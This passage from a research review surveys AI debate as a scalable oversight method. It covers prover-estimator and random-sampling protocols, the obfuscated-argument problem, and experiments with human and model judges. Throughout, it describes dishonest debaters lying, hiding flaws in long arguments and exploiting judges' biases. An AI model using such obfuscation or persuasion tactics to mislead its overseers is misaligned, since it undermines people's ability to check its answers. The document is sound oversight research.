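6. They repeat steps 2 to 5 until the claims are simple enough for a person, whose judgement then takes the place of Bob's new estimates.

Suppose Alice lies, and her answer depends on ten subclaims all being true. Both debaters know that exactly one is false, but not which one. Bob gives her answer a probability of 0. He then says that exactly one of the ten is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, which gives each a 90% chance of being true. His estimates are consistent with one another, so Alice gains nothing in step 4.

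She now picks a subclaim for a person to judge and bets that 90% is too low. She gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. Her expected gain and expected loss are both 0.09, so she breaks even on average. Betting that 90% is too high gives the same result. She could profit only if she knew more than Bob about where the flaw was, and in an obfuscated argument she doesn't.

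Alice receives a small reward at the start of the debate if Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer. An honest Bob agrees with true answers, so she earns this reward when she tells the truth and almost nothing when she lies, and training has to rely on that difference.

Bob can't treat the ten subclaims as independent, because ten independent chances of 90% would imply a 35% chance that all ten are true, which contradicts his opening estimate of 0. In the proof, he therefore gives a probability for every possible combination of true and false subclaims. Ten subclaims have 1,024 combinations, but 99 would have more than 10²⁹, so the method only works if Alice splits each claim into a few parts.

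The main theorem states that for any strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob against whom she gains nothing on average by lying, and that he needs only somewhat more computing power than she does if the number of subclaims is treated as fixed. With ten subclaims per round, the bound on his size includes a factor of about a billion. The proof constructs this Bob with a procedure that has to look up the true answers, which nobody could compute in a reasonable time. It gives no practical way to find him, so a developer would have to hope that training does.

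### Stability

Honest provers need protection too, because Bob can also lie. Suppose Alice gives a correct 100-step proof. Bob says the conclusion has a probability of 0 and claims that exactly one step is wrong, with a 1% chance of it being any given step. Alice knows that every step is right, but whichever one she picks, Bob is off by only one percentage point, so she gains very little by exposing him. An honest Bob would give the same numbers against an obfuscated argument.

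The protocol can therefore reward a true answer only if Alice has an argument that Bob can't overturn by spreading small doubts across many subclaims. The paper calls this condition ρ-stability (ρ is the Greek letter rho). An argument is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim has at most an ε chance of differing from the truth, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing, however the errors are correlated. The smaller ρ is, the less these errors can affect the conclusion.

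As an example, suppose everyone agrees to accept a claim if most of 99 published papers are sound and support it. The value of ρ depends on how close the vote is:

| Argument | Subclaims that must be wrong to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the claim | 17 of the 66 | about 4 |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim | 1 of the 50 | 50 |
| A proof with 100 steps | 1 of the 100 | 100 |

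To deny the first conclusion, Bob has to suppose that 17 of the 66 supporting papers are wrong. Even if he spreads his doubt evenly, he has to give each paper a 26% chance of being wrong. Alice knows the papers are sound, so she can pick any of them and win a substantial reward. In the second case, he only needs to give each paper a 2% chance of being wrong, so the argument is far less stable, although the rule and the number of papers are the same.

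A lack of stability makes the protocol less useful, because Alice loses if she gives a true answer but has only an unstable argument for it. The protocol still doesn't accept lies, since an honest Bob can beat a false argument that is unstable. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests dealing with mathematics separately. Debaters would have to prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, and would use the protocol for questions that depend on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

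The first version of the paper, from June 2025, defined stability incorrectly, and its main theorem contained an error. Three researchers who later became co-authors found the mistake, and the July 2026 version corrects it. The definition now uses each subclaim's overall probability instead of its probability given the other subclaims. The safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues relies on this protocol and predates the correction, so anyone building on the sketch should use the new definition.

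Barnes commented on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the post in which Brown-Cohen and Irving announced the protocol. She praised the technical work but didn't think it should change people's views much on whether obfuscation is a problem for methods that split up questions. She pointed out that stability excludes every argument in which errors can accumulate, including any proof that needs all its steps. The original difficulty was telling honest arguments of this kind from dishonest ones, and under the new protocol both lose.

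Even for stable arguments, the guarantee applies only at a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then finds his best reply. At that equilibrium, Alice answers all but a small share of questions correctly, provided that she also knows the answers to her own subclaims. To imitate this in training, the paper recommends updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her current strategy.

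### Picking subclaims at random

In 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol that handles the same stable arguments and doesn't need Bob's estimates. Each round has three steps:

1. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Her answers have to add up to her claim under a rule that everyone accepted in advance, such as a majority vote.
2. Bob works out how sensitive the argument is to errors. If ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately.
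3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that matter more to the conclusion, and the debate continues with that one.

At the end, a person judges the last subclaim, and Alice wins if she was right about it.

If Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim and the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so a random pick finds an error about 26% of the time. If she says that only 50 of 99 support it, a random pick might have just a 2% chance of finding the error, so Bob objects that the argument is too sensitive and wins on that ground. Bob doesn't need to know anything about the papers in either case, so it doesn't matter that neither debater can locate a flaw.

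Alice can lie at every level, so the chance of catching her shrinks as the argument gets deeper. With a ρ of 4 and two levels of splitting, one debate catches her at least one time in 16, and 47 debates give a 95% chance of catching her. Checking everything would mean judging 99 × 99 = 9,801 final claims. With five levels, it takes about 3,100 debates, each ending with a person judging one claim, instead of 9.5 billion checks.

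The guarantee is also stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate. Honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is each debater's best choice whatever the other does. Li and colleagues argue that training towards such an equilibrium is more stable in practice than training towards a Stackelberg equilibrium. The result also applies to each question, whereas the earlier theorem allows some wrong answers as long as lying gives no advantage on average.

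Bob's part is now largely mechanical. For a complicated rule, he has to solve a linear program, a type of optimisation problem, to find ρ and the weights. For a majority vote, an ordinary computer program could do his part, which takes only simple arithmetic and a random number. The debate is then much like an audit in which the auditor checks a random sample of the receipts and refuses accounts that a single bad receipt could overturn.

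Li and colleagues also proved that no other protocol can do much better in this setting. If the best available argument has a sensitivity of ρ at each of d levels, any method needs on the order of ρ^d human answers to find a flaw reliably, even if an honest Bob helps the judge and both can read the entire argument from the start. Barnes and Christiano had suspected in 2020 that debate could verify only arguments in which a random search would find the flaw. The theorem confirms this for methods that treat human judgement as a black box. To get around it, a protocol would have to use some knowledge of how people arrive at their judgements, or relax that assumption in some other way. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement as the classic proofs require.

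Some robust questions may not need a second debater. In *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi designed protocols in which one AI system proves its answer to the judge without an opponent. One version works when the final answer would stay the same even if a small share of the human judgements behind it were wrong. However, the whole computation has to be fixed in advance, whereas Li and colleagues' protocol lets Alice split up her claims as the debate goes on.

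### What is usable now

Some of these ideas work with existing models and no further training. For a literature review, one model could record each decision to include or exclude a study and the passage that decision was based on. A second model would flag the most doubtful decision for a person to check. This is the basic form of doubly-efficient debate, and it suits any task whose full record is short enough to write out. Without training, though, nothing ensures that the second model will spot the errors that matter.

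Random checks like those of Li and colleagues don't depend on a skilled critic. They suit questions where many separate items support a conclusion and everyone agrees how to combine them. If 66 of 99 papers support a claim, for example, a reviewer could check 11 of the 66 at random. If the claim were false under the agreed rule, the reviewer would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one bad paper. The rule itself could still be wrong, for example if journals rarely publish studies that find no effect, and no protocol in this family would detect that.

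Prover-estimator debate is further from use. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train language models with it on multiple-choice questions about long passages, and describe their work as the first full test of this kind. They trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and larger language models judged the final claims. Training didn't work at any size. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims drifted away from the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave nearly every claim a probability close to 50% even though it could read the passage.

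Guan and Hou's evidence is too weak to show that a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn is to blame, as they claim. The smallest prover hardly changed during training, so we can learn little from the experiment about where successful training would lead. The final judgements were also unreliable, which would have made learning harder under any protocol. The results do suggest that a developer needs models that can split up a claim sensibly before the theory becomes relevant.

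The theorems also depend on facts about real tasks that nobody has yet established. The most important is how often a true answer has a stable argument. Researchers can calculate ρ for a majority vote, but they haven't measured it for the arguments that models give about code, experiments or policy. They also don't know how often a model can correctly answer all the subclaims it proposes, or whether people judge the final claims without systematic errors that a debater could exploit. Guan and Hou didn't test obfuscation, but they recommend testing it with deep arguments that contain deliberately hidden flaws, once training is stable enough for the results to be meaningful.

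## Experiments with human debaters and human judges

All of these protocols rely on a person's final decision, and the quality of that decision is hard to test. Debate is meant for questions that people can't check, but an experimenter can grade a judge's verdict only if somebody knows the right answer.

The usual way around this problem is sandwiching, a test of oversight methods that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The name comes from placing an AI system between people who know less about a task than it does and people who know more. The non-experts attempt the task with the system's help, knowing that it may mislead them. The experts only supply the correct answers. If the non-experts become nearly as accurate as the experts, the oversight method has worked, at least for a knowledge gap of that size. In debate studies up to 2023, people mostly played the AI debaters too, standing in for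 more capable systems that didn't exist yet.

### OpenAI's physics debates

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, describe how a team at OpenAI spent the second half of 2019 running debates between people. One debater defended the right answer honestly, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team tried questions about a text that the judge could see only in quotations, but settled on puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*, because these forced judges to deal with unfamiliar concepts. One puzzle asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. (It stays the same.)

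At first, the debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters. The team planned to show the transcripts to large numbers of workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, but found that they rushed. The team then tried better judges who could question the debaters, but debates still failed even when very smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The team then gave up statistical comparisons and aimed for judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time, in ten minutes at most.

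The team added most of the later rules to counter tricks that dishonest debaters had used. In free-text debates, they ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them or changed the subject. The team therefore made the debates recursive. Each side backed its position with a few short claims and objected to the other side's claims. The next round dealt with a single disputed objection, and so on until the judge had only one narrow point to decide. Both debaters wrote at the same time, and both had to make a positive case. Otherwise a dishonest debater could break down the problem in a misleading way and then say only true things within that breakdown.

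Narrowing the debate exposed another weakness. Debaters had only 250 characters for a whole argument, too few to define unfamiliar terms, so a dishonest debater could later claim to have meant whatever was convenient. To address this, the team added cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate, such as just after the opponent made a claim. The copy doesn't know what happened next, and different copies can't confer. A dishonest debater must either settle every detail in advance, which gives the honest debater definite claims to attack, or risk contradictory answers that the honest debater can quote to the judge.

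Cross-examination involves copying a debater, which is easy with an AI model. For human debaters, Barnes and colleagues designed an approximation with two teammates on each side. In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions take exponential time to check. The team thought it also helped in practice, but obfuscated arguments then became the main obstacle.

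These experiments show that debate can fail even with intelligent judges and sensible rules. We can't infer from them how often it fails in ordinary use, because the team was looking for failures and even let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

### Stories the judge has not read

Researchers at New York University (NYU) ran more conventional tests, using multiple-choice questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, mostly science fiction. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one, with up to three quotations per argument. Judges could consult the story for only 90 seconds. On the half or so of the questions with the most tempting wrong answers, judges were right 68% of the time with the story alone and 73%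 with the quotations added. Showing them the arguments as well didn't help further, and they were right 72% of the time.

One possible reason was that the writers never replied to each other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of rebuttals and gave judges up to five minutes for each judgement. Judges were right 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations, 72.8% with the opening arguments added, and 72.2% after reading the rebuttals. These differences could be due to chance. When the team paid judges to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, the share of wrong answers fell to between 13% and 14%, with or without arguments.

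The first clear gain from debate came a year later, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). The study used the same collection of questions but didn't let judges open the story. They saw only what the debaters wrote and the short passages they quoted, which software marked as genuine. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer, could question the debaters, and decided whether to continue. In the consultancy sessions, one person argued for an answer that was wrong half the time, with twice as much space per turn as a debater.

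| Format | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | 2.7 |
| Consultancy with a person | 96 | 74% | 4.0 |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | 3.8 |
| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 76 | 80% | 4.2 |

The best possible score was probably about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. Debate between people therefore closed most of the gap between guessing and full knowledge of the story. Consultants revealed more of the story than debaters did (5.8% against 3.5%), but their judges still did worse, so quotations alone can't explain debate's advantage over consultancy. When a human consultant argued for the wrong answer, the judge believed it 40% of the time.

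One published transcript shows how an opposing debater can help a judge. The judge must decide whether Pashkov, a Russian spy, sells small arms to some Cubans because he wants to use them as scapegoats, which is the correct answer, or because he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans. The judge starts at 50% for the scapegoat answer and drops to 30% after the opening statements, partly because they overlooked a quotation. The honest debater points this out, explains that the other side's quotations come from earlier in the story, and quotes a passage in which Pashkov plants an invoice for ammunition in a stolen car. The judge moves to 60% and then to 99%. In a consultancy on the same question, the judge got it wrong. Michael and colleagues picked this example because it was striking, so it doesn't show how often an opponent helps in this way.

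The ten-point gap is encouraging, but with this many sessions the true gap could be anywhere from about zero to 20 points. The comparison also favoured debate somewhat, because the team introduced consultancy only in June 2023, when participants had already practised debates for months. Judges were overconfident too. Of the verdicts they gave with at least 95% confidence after debates between people, 88% were correct. The scoring rule penalised confident mistakes and deducted a little for each extra round. A judge who immediately answered "50/50" would have scored −1, which is worse than the average for debates between people (−0.89) but better than the average for human consultancies (−1.24).

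Judges got about 24 of the human debates wrong. In 46% of these, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could reply. Requiring at least two rounds would prevent judges from stopping this early, with almost no drawback.

It isn't clear which change produced the gain that Parrish and colleagues didn't find, because Michael's team made three at once. They hid the story from judges, let judges ask questions and let debates continue for as long as the judge wanted. With no fixed end to the debate, a dishonest debater always has to expect another reply. Hiding the story keeps judges from relying on their own reading, and this may better model a person overseeing a system that knows far more than they do.

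### Judges who already have an opinion

Nearly all the NYU judges started close to 50%, with no reason to favour either answer, but people who oversee AI systems will often have opinions already. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported a study of 507 people that took this into account. The questions covered ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules, with ten pairs of specific statements on each. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market, and the false one is that the government funded research into such flights and dropped it as not viable.

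Each participant in the main experiment went through the following steps:

1. They chose between two general statements, such as whether anyone has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The team used the answers to balance the number of people with true and false general beliefs.
2. They chose between the two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.
3. They read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the specific statements, with three turns each of up to 100 words.
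4. They chose again and rated their confidence again.

Asking the same person before and after the debate separates what it taught them from what they already knew. Each person judged only one debate, so nothing carried over from an earlier one. The team told participants not to look anything up.

Among the 92 people who answered a question before and after reading a debate about it, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who questioned a single consultant instead, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The final scores are only nine points apart, which could easily be chance in groups this small. The changes in individual answers are better evidence. After a debate, 19 of the 54 people who started out wrong switched to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who started out right switched to the wrong one. After a consultancy, 16 people switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one.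 Average confidence rose from 58 to 68 after a debate and from 57 to 73 after a consultancy, even though consultancy did not improve accuracy.

Two more groups of judges read the same kind of debate before discussing it with others. Across all 324 judges, including these groups, accuracy rose from 48% to 59% after they read the debate. This gain of about ten points is probably a better estimate of the benefit than the 16 points in the main experiment, where judges happened to start below chance. It is useful, but judges who are still wrong four times in ten can't provide reliable oversight.

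In the main experiment, people with a false general belief improved the most, from 20% to 44% of questions answered correctly. People with a true general belief went from 62% to 70%. Neither change is statistically significant on its own.

Judges who were less confident at the start gained about four points more than confident ones, but this could be chance. Confidence after the debate was more informative. Accuracy was about 61% across all the verdicts in this analysis and 75% among the 28% of verdicts with a confidence of at least 85. A developer could therefore accept confident verdicts and send the rest for further checking, while still expecting a quarter of the confident ones to be wrong.

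After the debate, Carro and colleagues also asked 89 people about a different statement on the same topic, to see whether they had learned something general. These people scored 58.4%, not significantly better than guessing. Because this score is close to the main group's, the team infers that the benefit carries over. However, the uncertainty on the difference runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so it is still unclear whether it does.

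In the 2025 study *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues had people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs judge AI debates about factual claims on COVID-19 and climate change, topics on which people hold stronger views. According to Carro and colleagues, the human judges in this study started out more accurate and gained less. Model judges did better with debate than with consultancy, and those given a human-like persona did better than both the human judges and the models without one. Together, the two studies suggest that debate can shift mistaken beliefs on both familiar and unfamiliar subjects. Neither covers moral or political disputes, where there is no agreed answer to measure accuracy against.

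### Model judges and mixed panels

Carro's team gave the same debates to language models, most of which did not improve:

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People (main experiment) | 41% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 63% |
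| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 59% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma are statistically significant. The paper's title says that people correct their judgements through debate and weaker models do not. That is true of these results but easy to misread, because the comparison doesn't show that people are better judges of arguments. All the larger models were far more accurate than the people, even after the debate. They had probably seen the facts in their training data, so they had little to learn from a debate and might be talked out of what they knew. The people were close to guessing, so they had much more to gain.

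To get round this, the researchers instructed models to hold a true or a false general belief. With a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 went from 13% to 8% after reading a debate and GPT-5.2 went from 17% to 6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20%. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned belief and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough. A model that keeps its false belief may just be following the first instruction.

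The order of the arguments affected the small open models' verdicts even when the models had no assigned belief. Gemma was right 68% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27% when it came second. Llama was right 83% and 42% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant effect of order. Anyone using a small model as a judge should run each debate in both orders and distrust verdicts that change.

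In the mixed protocol, 105 people read a debate and then discussed it in writing with two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, each arguing for one of the two statements. The team didn't tell participants who they were talking to. Participants' accuracy rose from 50.5% to 54.3% after the debate and 57.1% after the discussion, but neither increase was statistically significant. Their confidence rose from 63 to 76. When people held the discussion among themselves, accuracy stayed at about 62 to 63%, while confidence rose by five points.

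Voting without discussion looks more promising. The researchers grouped the verdicts of people who had read the same debate into threes, and the majority was right 62.5% of the time. Weighting the votes by confidence raised this to 65.3%. They formed these groups after the experiment, so the figures give a developer a reason to test voting in advance. Voting requires three judges instead of one, but no meeting or extra software.

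### What stronger debaters might change

None of these studies had debaters with far more general ability than their judges. At NYU, the same people took turns debating and judging, and the debaters' main advantage was that they had read the story. The judge could settle most questions after seeing quotes that made up less than a twentieth of it, but experts can't quote their intuition in the same way. Claude Opus 4.5 presumably knew much more than the participants about fusion or mirror molecules, but the statements were short and factual, and no domain expert had checked them.

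These debaters also weren't trained to win. Parrish's writers received bonuses when judges believed them, and the NYU students competed on a leaderboard, but these incentives were limited. Claude Opus 4.5 only had instructions to be persuasive. Michael and colleagues accept that debate may be vulnerable to dishonest strategies their students never found. Reading the transcripts can't settle this, because the reader would have to invent a better lie and guess whether the judge would have believed it. Reinforcement learning would search for such lies automatically, so high accuracy with untrained debaters is weak evidence that judges would stay accurate after debaters are trained.

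The experimenters also made the judge's task easier than it would be in practice by guaranteeing that exactly one of two answers was right and telling the judges so. A judge who caught one debater lying could then choose the other answer. Outside the laboratory, both answers may be wrong, or both debaters may make the same mistake.

### The cost of human judgement

The studies differ greatly in how much they asked of their judges:

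| Study | Judges | Selection and training | Length of a judgement | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes and colleagues | online workers, then better judges | repeated changes of judge pool | target of 10 minutes, sometimes about an hour | – |
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 194 | reading test taken by 400 people, 249 passed | about 1 minute | $0.15, plus $0.40 if correct |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 16 | 144 applicants, 32 in a trial | about 2 minutes for arguments and rebuttals in the trial | bonus of up to $0.60 |
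| Michael and colleagues | 19, who also debated | months of practice, regular feedback sessions | about 1,000 words | hourly wage |
| Carro and colleagues | 507 kept of about 690 | none beyond an attention check | up to 600 words of debate | £10.40 to £19.63 an hour |

Human debaters cost more than judges. In the one-turn study, 112 writers applied, 24 completed a paid qualification task, and the team kept 14. They earned about $25 for a set of 14 arguments, so a pair of opposing arguments cost roughly $3.60, while a judge's verdict cost about 43 cents. Michael's team recruited 12 members of NYU's debate team, all with at least a year of competitive experience. Getting from the first pilots to final results took nearly a year, partly because the researchers had to build the debating platform. Individual debates could also be slow. In the transcript about Pashkov, the judge apologises for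 a mistake made the week before.

Using AI models as debaters removes most of this work. Carro's team needed only a survey and untrained judges recruited through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. It discarded about a quarter of the responses, mainly to remove inattentive participants and to balance the groups. Judges in the debate condition were paid an average of £16.93 an hour, or about £4.20 per verdict if a session takes 15 minutes, before fees and discarded responses. To have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two debate formats, a developer would need about 390 judges for each, at a total cost of roughly £3,300.

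## Experiments with models that were not trained to debate

Using a weaker model as the judge removes most of this cost and lets researchers compare many debaters, judges and kinds of question. Several teams have done this with debaters that were not trained on the results of their debates. Their experiments are the most direct evidence of what a developer could gain from using debate with existing models.

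### The digit game

The earliest of these experiments, the 2018 digit game, didn't involve language. Irving and colleagues used images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained the judge to name a digit from a few random pixels of its strokes, and then didn't train it any further. During the game, the judge sees only the pixels that the debaters reveal.

The debaters were search programs similar to those that play Go. Before each move, a debater tried out 10,000 continuations of the game and checked how the judge would respond. It needed no training because it could consult the actual judge this often. The table gives the judge's accuracy:

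| Pixels revealed | Random pixels | Debate, liar can change the lie | Debate, liar names a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Making the liar commit to one false digit produced about half of the gain with six pixels and more than two-thirds of it with four. Without that rule, the liar wins if the judge picks any wrong digit. The honest debater has two or three pixels to rule out all nine wrong digits, and the liar can look at them before deciding which one to aim for. With the rule, the judge compares only two digits. If the image is a 2 and the liar has to say "7" at the start, the honest debater can reveal pixels from the bottom stroke of the 2, where a 7 is blank. The liar could still choose any false digit, because the team tried all nine for each image and counted the one that worked best for the liar.

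Irving and colleagues relate this to the theory of short debates, noting that a debate has far fewer possible arguments to cover if a debater declares its position in advance. Later experiments with language models also fix each debater's position before the arguing starts.

The experiment compared pixels chosen in a debate with random pixels, not with pixels chosen by a single debater, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from having an opponent. The game was also unusually hard to cheat at, because debaters couldn't lie about the pixels they revealed.

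### A text that only the debaters can read

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had debaters quote from a story and used software to check the quotations. The stories came from the same science fiction collection as in the NYU studies, and each question had one right answer and one tempting wrong answer. The debaters could read the whole story, but the judge couldn't read any of it. Each debater wrote up to 150 words in each of three rounds. A consultant could write 300 per round, so judges had about the same amount to read in both formats.

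The team made the debaters more persuasive without training them. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another copy, which had no access to the story, picked the version most likely to convince a judge.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A model that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed about 60% of the gap for the model judge. The team selected the 21 human judges from 30 people after a training phase. The judges did equally well whether they questioned the debaters or just read a finished transcript. When the team kept only verdicts on finished debates given with at least 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained and accuracy rose to 94%.

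The mistakes help explain what the opponent contributed. In 74% of the consultancies that people misjudged, they had failed to get the consultant to reveal the passage that would have disproved its answer. An opposing debater has a reason to find and quote that passage. In 67% of the misjudged debates, the honest debater had chosen quotations badly.

Quotations helped the model judge more than arguments did. Its accuracy fell when debaters could argue but not quote, and rose above its level in normal debates when they could only quote. This suggests that the debaters' own words helped the wrong side more than the right one. Much of debate's advantage on this task may therefore come from having two debaters search the story for evidence.

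Khan's team also held a tournament between 20 debaters, built from four language models with different ways of selecting arguments. Debaters that were more persuasive overall had a bigger advantage when they defended the right answer, so judges became more accurate as debaters got better at winning. In consultancy, more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate. The debate results are encouraging for debate training, but picking the best of 16 arguments is a much weaker search for winning tactics than training would be.

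The model judges preferred longer arguments even when these were worse, and they sometimes believed unverified quotations despite instructions not to. Developers should expect these weaknesses. Khan and colleagues dealt with the preference for length by setting strict word limits.

### Debates with nothing hidden

The gains largely disappeared when Khan's team gave the judge the same information as the debaters. Copies of GPT-4 debated general knowledge and reasoning questions from ten benchmarks, and GPT-4 also judged. Debate did worse than the best method without debate on every benchmark except TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Debates between copies of GPT-4 also didn't help Claude 2, a weaker model, answer more questions correctly. The team suspected that Claude 2 couldn't reason well enough about the arguments. On very hard science questions, the debaters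 knew too little to make a persuasive case.

A much larger study from Google DeepMind in 2024 confirmed that hidden information matters. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran debates on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic, science and questions about images. Gemini Pro 1.5 played both debaters, and four models took turns as judge. The table compares debate with the same judge answering alone:

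| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Text questions with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | no gain | debate worse |
| GPT-3.5 | debate better | debate slightly better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | debate better | no clear difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | debate better | debate worse |

Even where debate helped, judges did better when they could read the article themselves. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself, so GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 are the best guide to how much debate helps a weaker judge. Those two gained little or nothing from debate when they could see everything the debaters saw.

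Debate beat consultancy on every task. But Kenton and colleagues consider consultancy a weak standard, because the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would score 50%. When they counted only cases in which the model defended the answer it would have chosen itself, consultancy was at least as accurate as debate. Debate was still much better at exposing wrong answers, though it also led judges to reject more right ones.

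Accuracy can be a misleading measure of a judge in this setting. On the text questions with nothing hidden, the model's own choice was right 84% of the time, so a judge who always agreed with the model would also be right 84% of the time. But that judge would give every answer the same reward, and the model would learn nothing from it.

### A critic for code and logic puzzles

The 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues avoids both of these problems. The solver writes its own answer and defends it, so nobody assigns the consultant a false position. The team also scored judges by macro-F1, which penalises a judge who accepts everything.

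Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for right answers and one for wrong answers. For right answers, precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that the judge accepts. The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. The F1 score for wrong answers uses the same formula, but precision is the share of rejected answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects.

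Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right. One judge accepts all 100, and another accepts 55 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones. Both reach the correct verdict 70 times. But the first judge's F1 scores are 0.82 on right answers and 0 on wrong ones, which average to a macro-F1 of 0.41. The second judge's are 0.79 and 0.50, for a macro-F1 of 0.64.

The study used 976 programming contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver has to work out a rule from example grids and produce a new grid exactly. The judge could see the whole problem and the answer. In debates, the critic first said whether it agreed with the answer, and the solver and critic then exchanged arguments. The same model played solver and critic, with a weaker model as judge:

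| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | code | 73.7%, 65.2% | 14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | logic | 62.5%, 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | logic | 60.5%, 28.8% | 15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | code | 67.7%, 59.0% | 1.4 points (not significant) |
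| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

The gains are in points of macro-F1, where one point is 0.01. The two gains on logic were measured on only 120 puzzles, so they could plausibly be as small as 6 points or as large as 23 to 26. For the two pairings without a clear gain, the data make a benefit of more than about 3 to 5 points unlikely.

In the three pairings that gained from debate, judges accepted 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers than in consultancy, and rejected about as many right ones. If the verdicts are used as rewards, reducing false acceptances is more valuable than reducing false rejections, because accepting a wrong answer teaches the model to produce more like it, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward.

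The effect of adding a critic depended on how the judge erred when it saw only the answer. Qwen3.5-35B had accepted answers too readily, and after reading the critic's opening it accepted 35 percentage points fewer of the wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.5 had rejected answers too readily, and with the critic it accepted 33 points more of the right answers but also 8.5 points more of the wrong ones.

### One critique was enough

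Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening message. Leaving out the later exchanges made no measurable difference in the pairings where debate helped, and the judge gave the same verdict with or without them in 94 to 99% of cases. Kenton's team had also found no significant difference between one round and three. The tasks may partly explain this, since if a program fails on one valid input, the critic only has to name that input. Untrained debaters may also not know how to use a longer debate.

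Giving a judge more text from one side did not have the same benefit as adding a critic. When Elasky's team used two independent consultants instead of one on the code problems, the Qwen3.5-35B judge did no better and the smaller Qwen3-4B judge did worse.

The team then varied the judge and its instructions, while keeping the Qwen3.5-122B debaters' answers and arguments the same. The original instructions told the judge to treat the solver's defence as biased and to work through an example before deciding. The simpler version left this out. The table shows macro-F1:

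| Judge and instructions | Answer only | Answer and one critique | Consultancy | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 0.661 | 0.846 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 0.746 | 0.847 | 0.774 | 0.847 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 0.801 | 0.847 | 0.805 | 0.837 |
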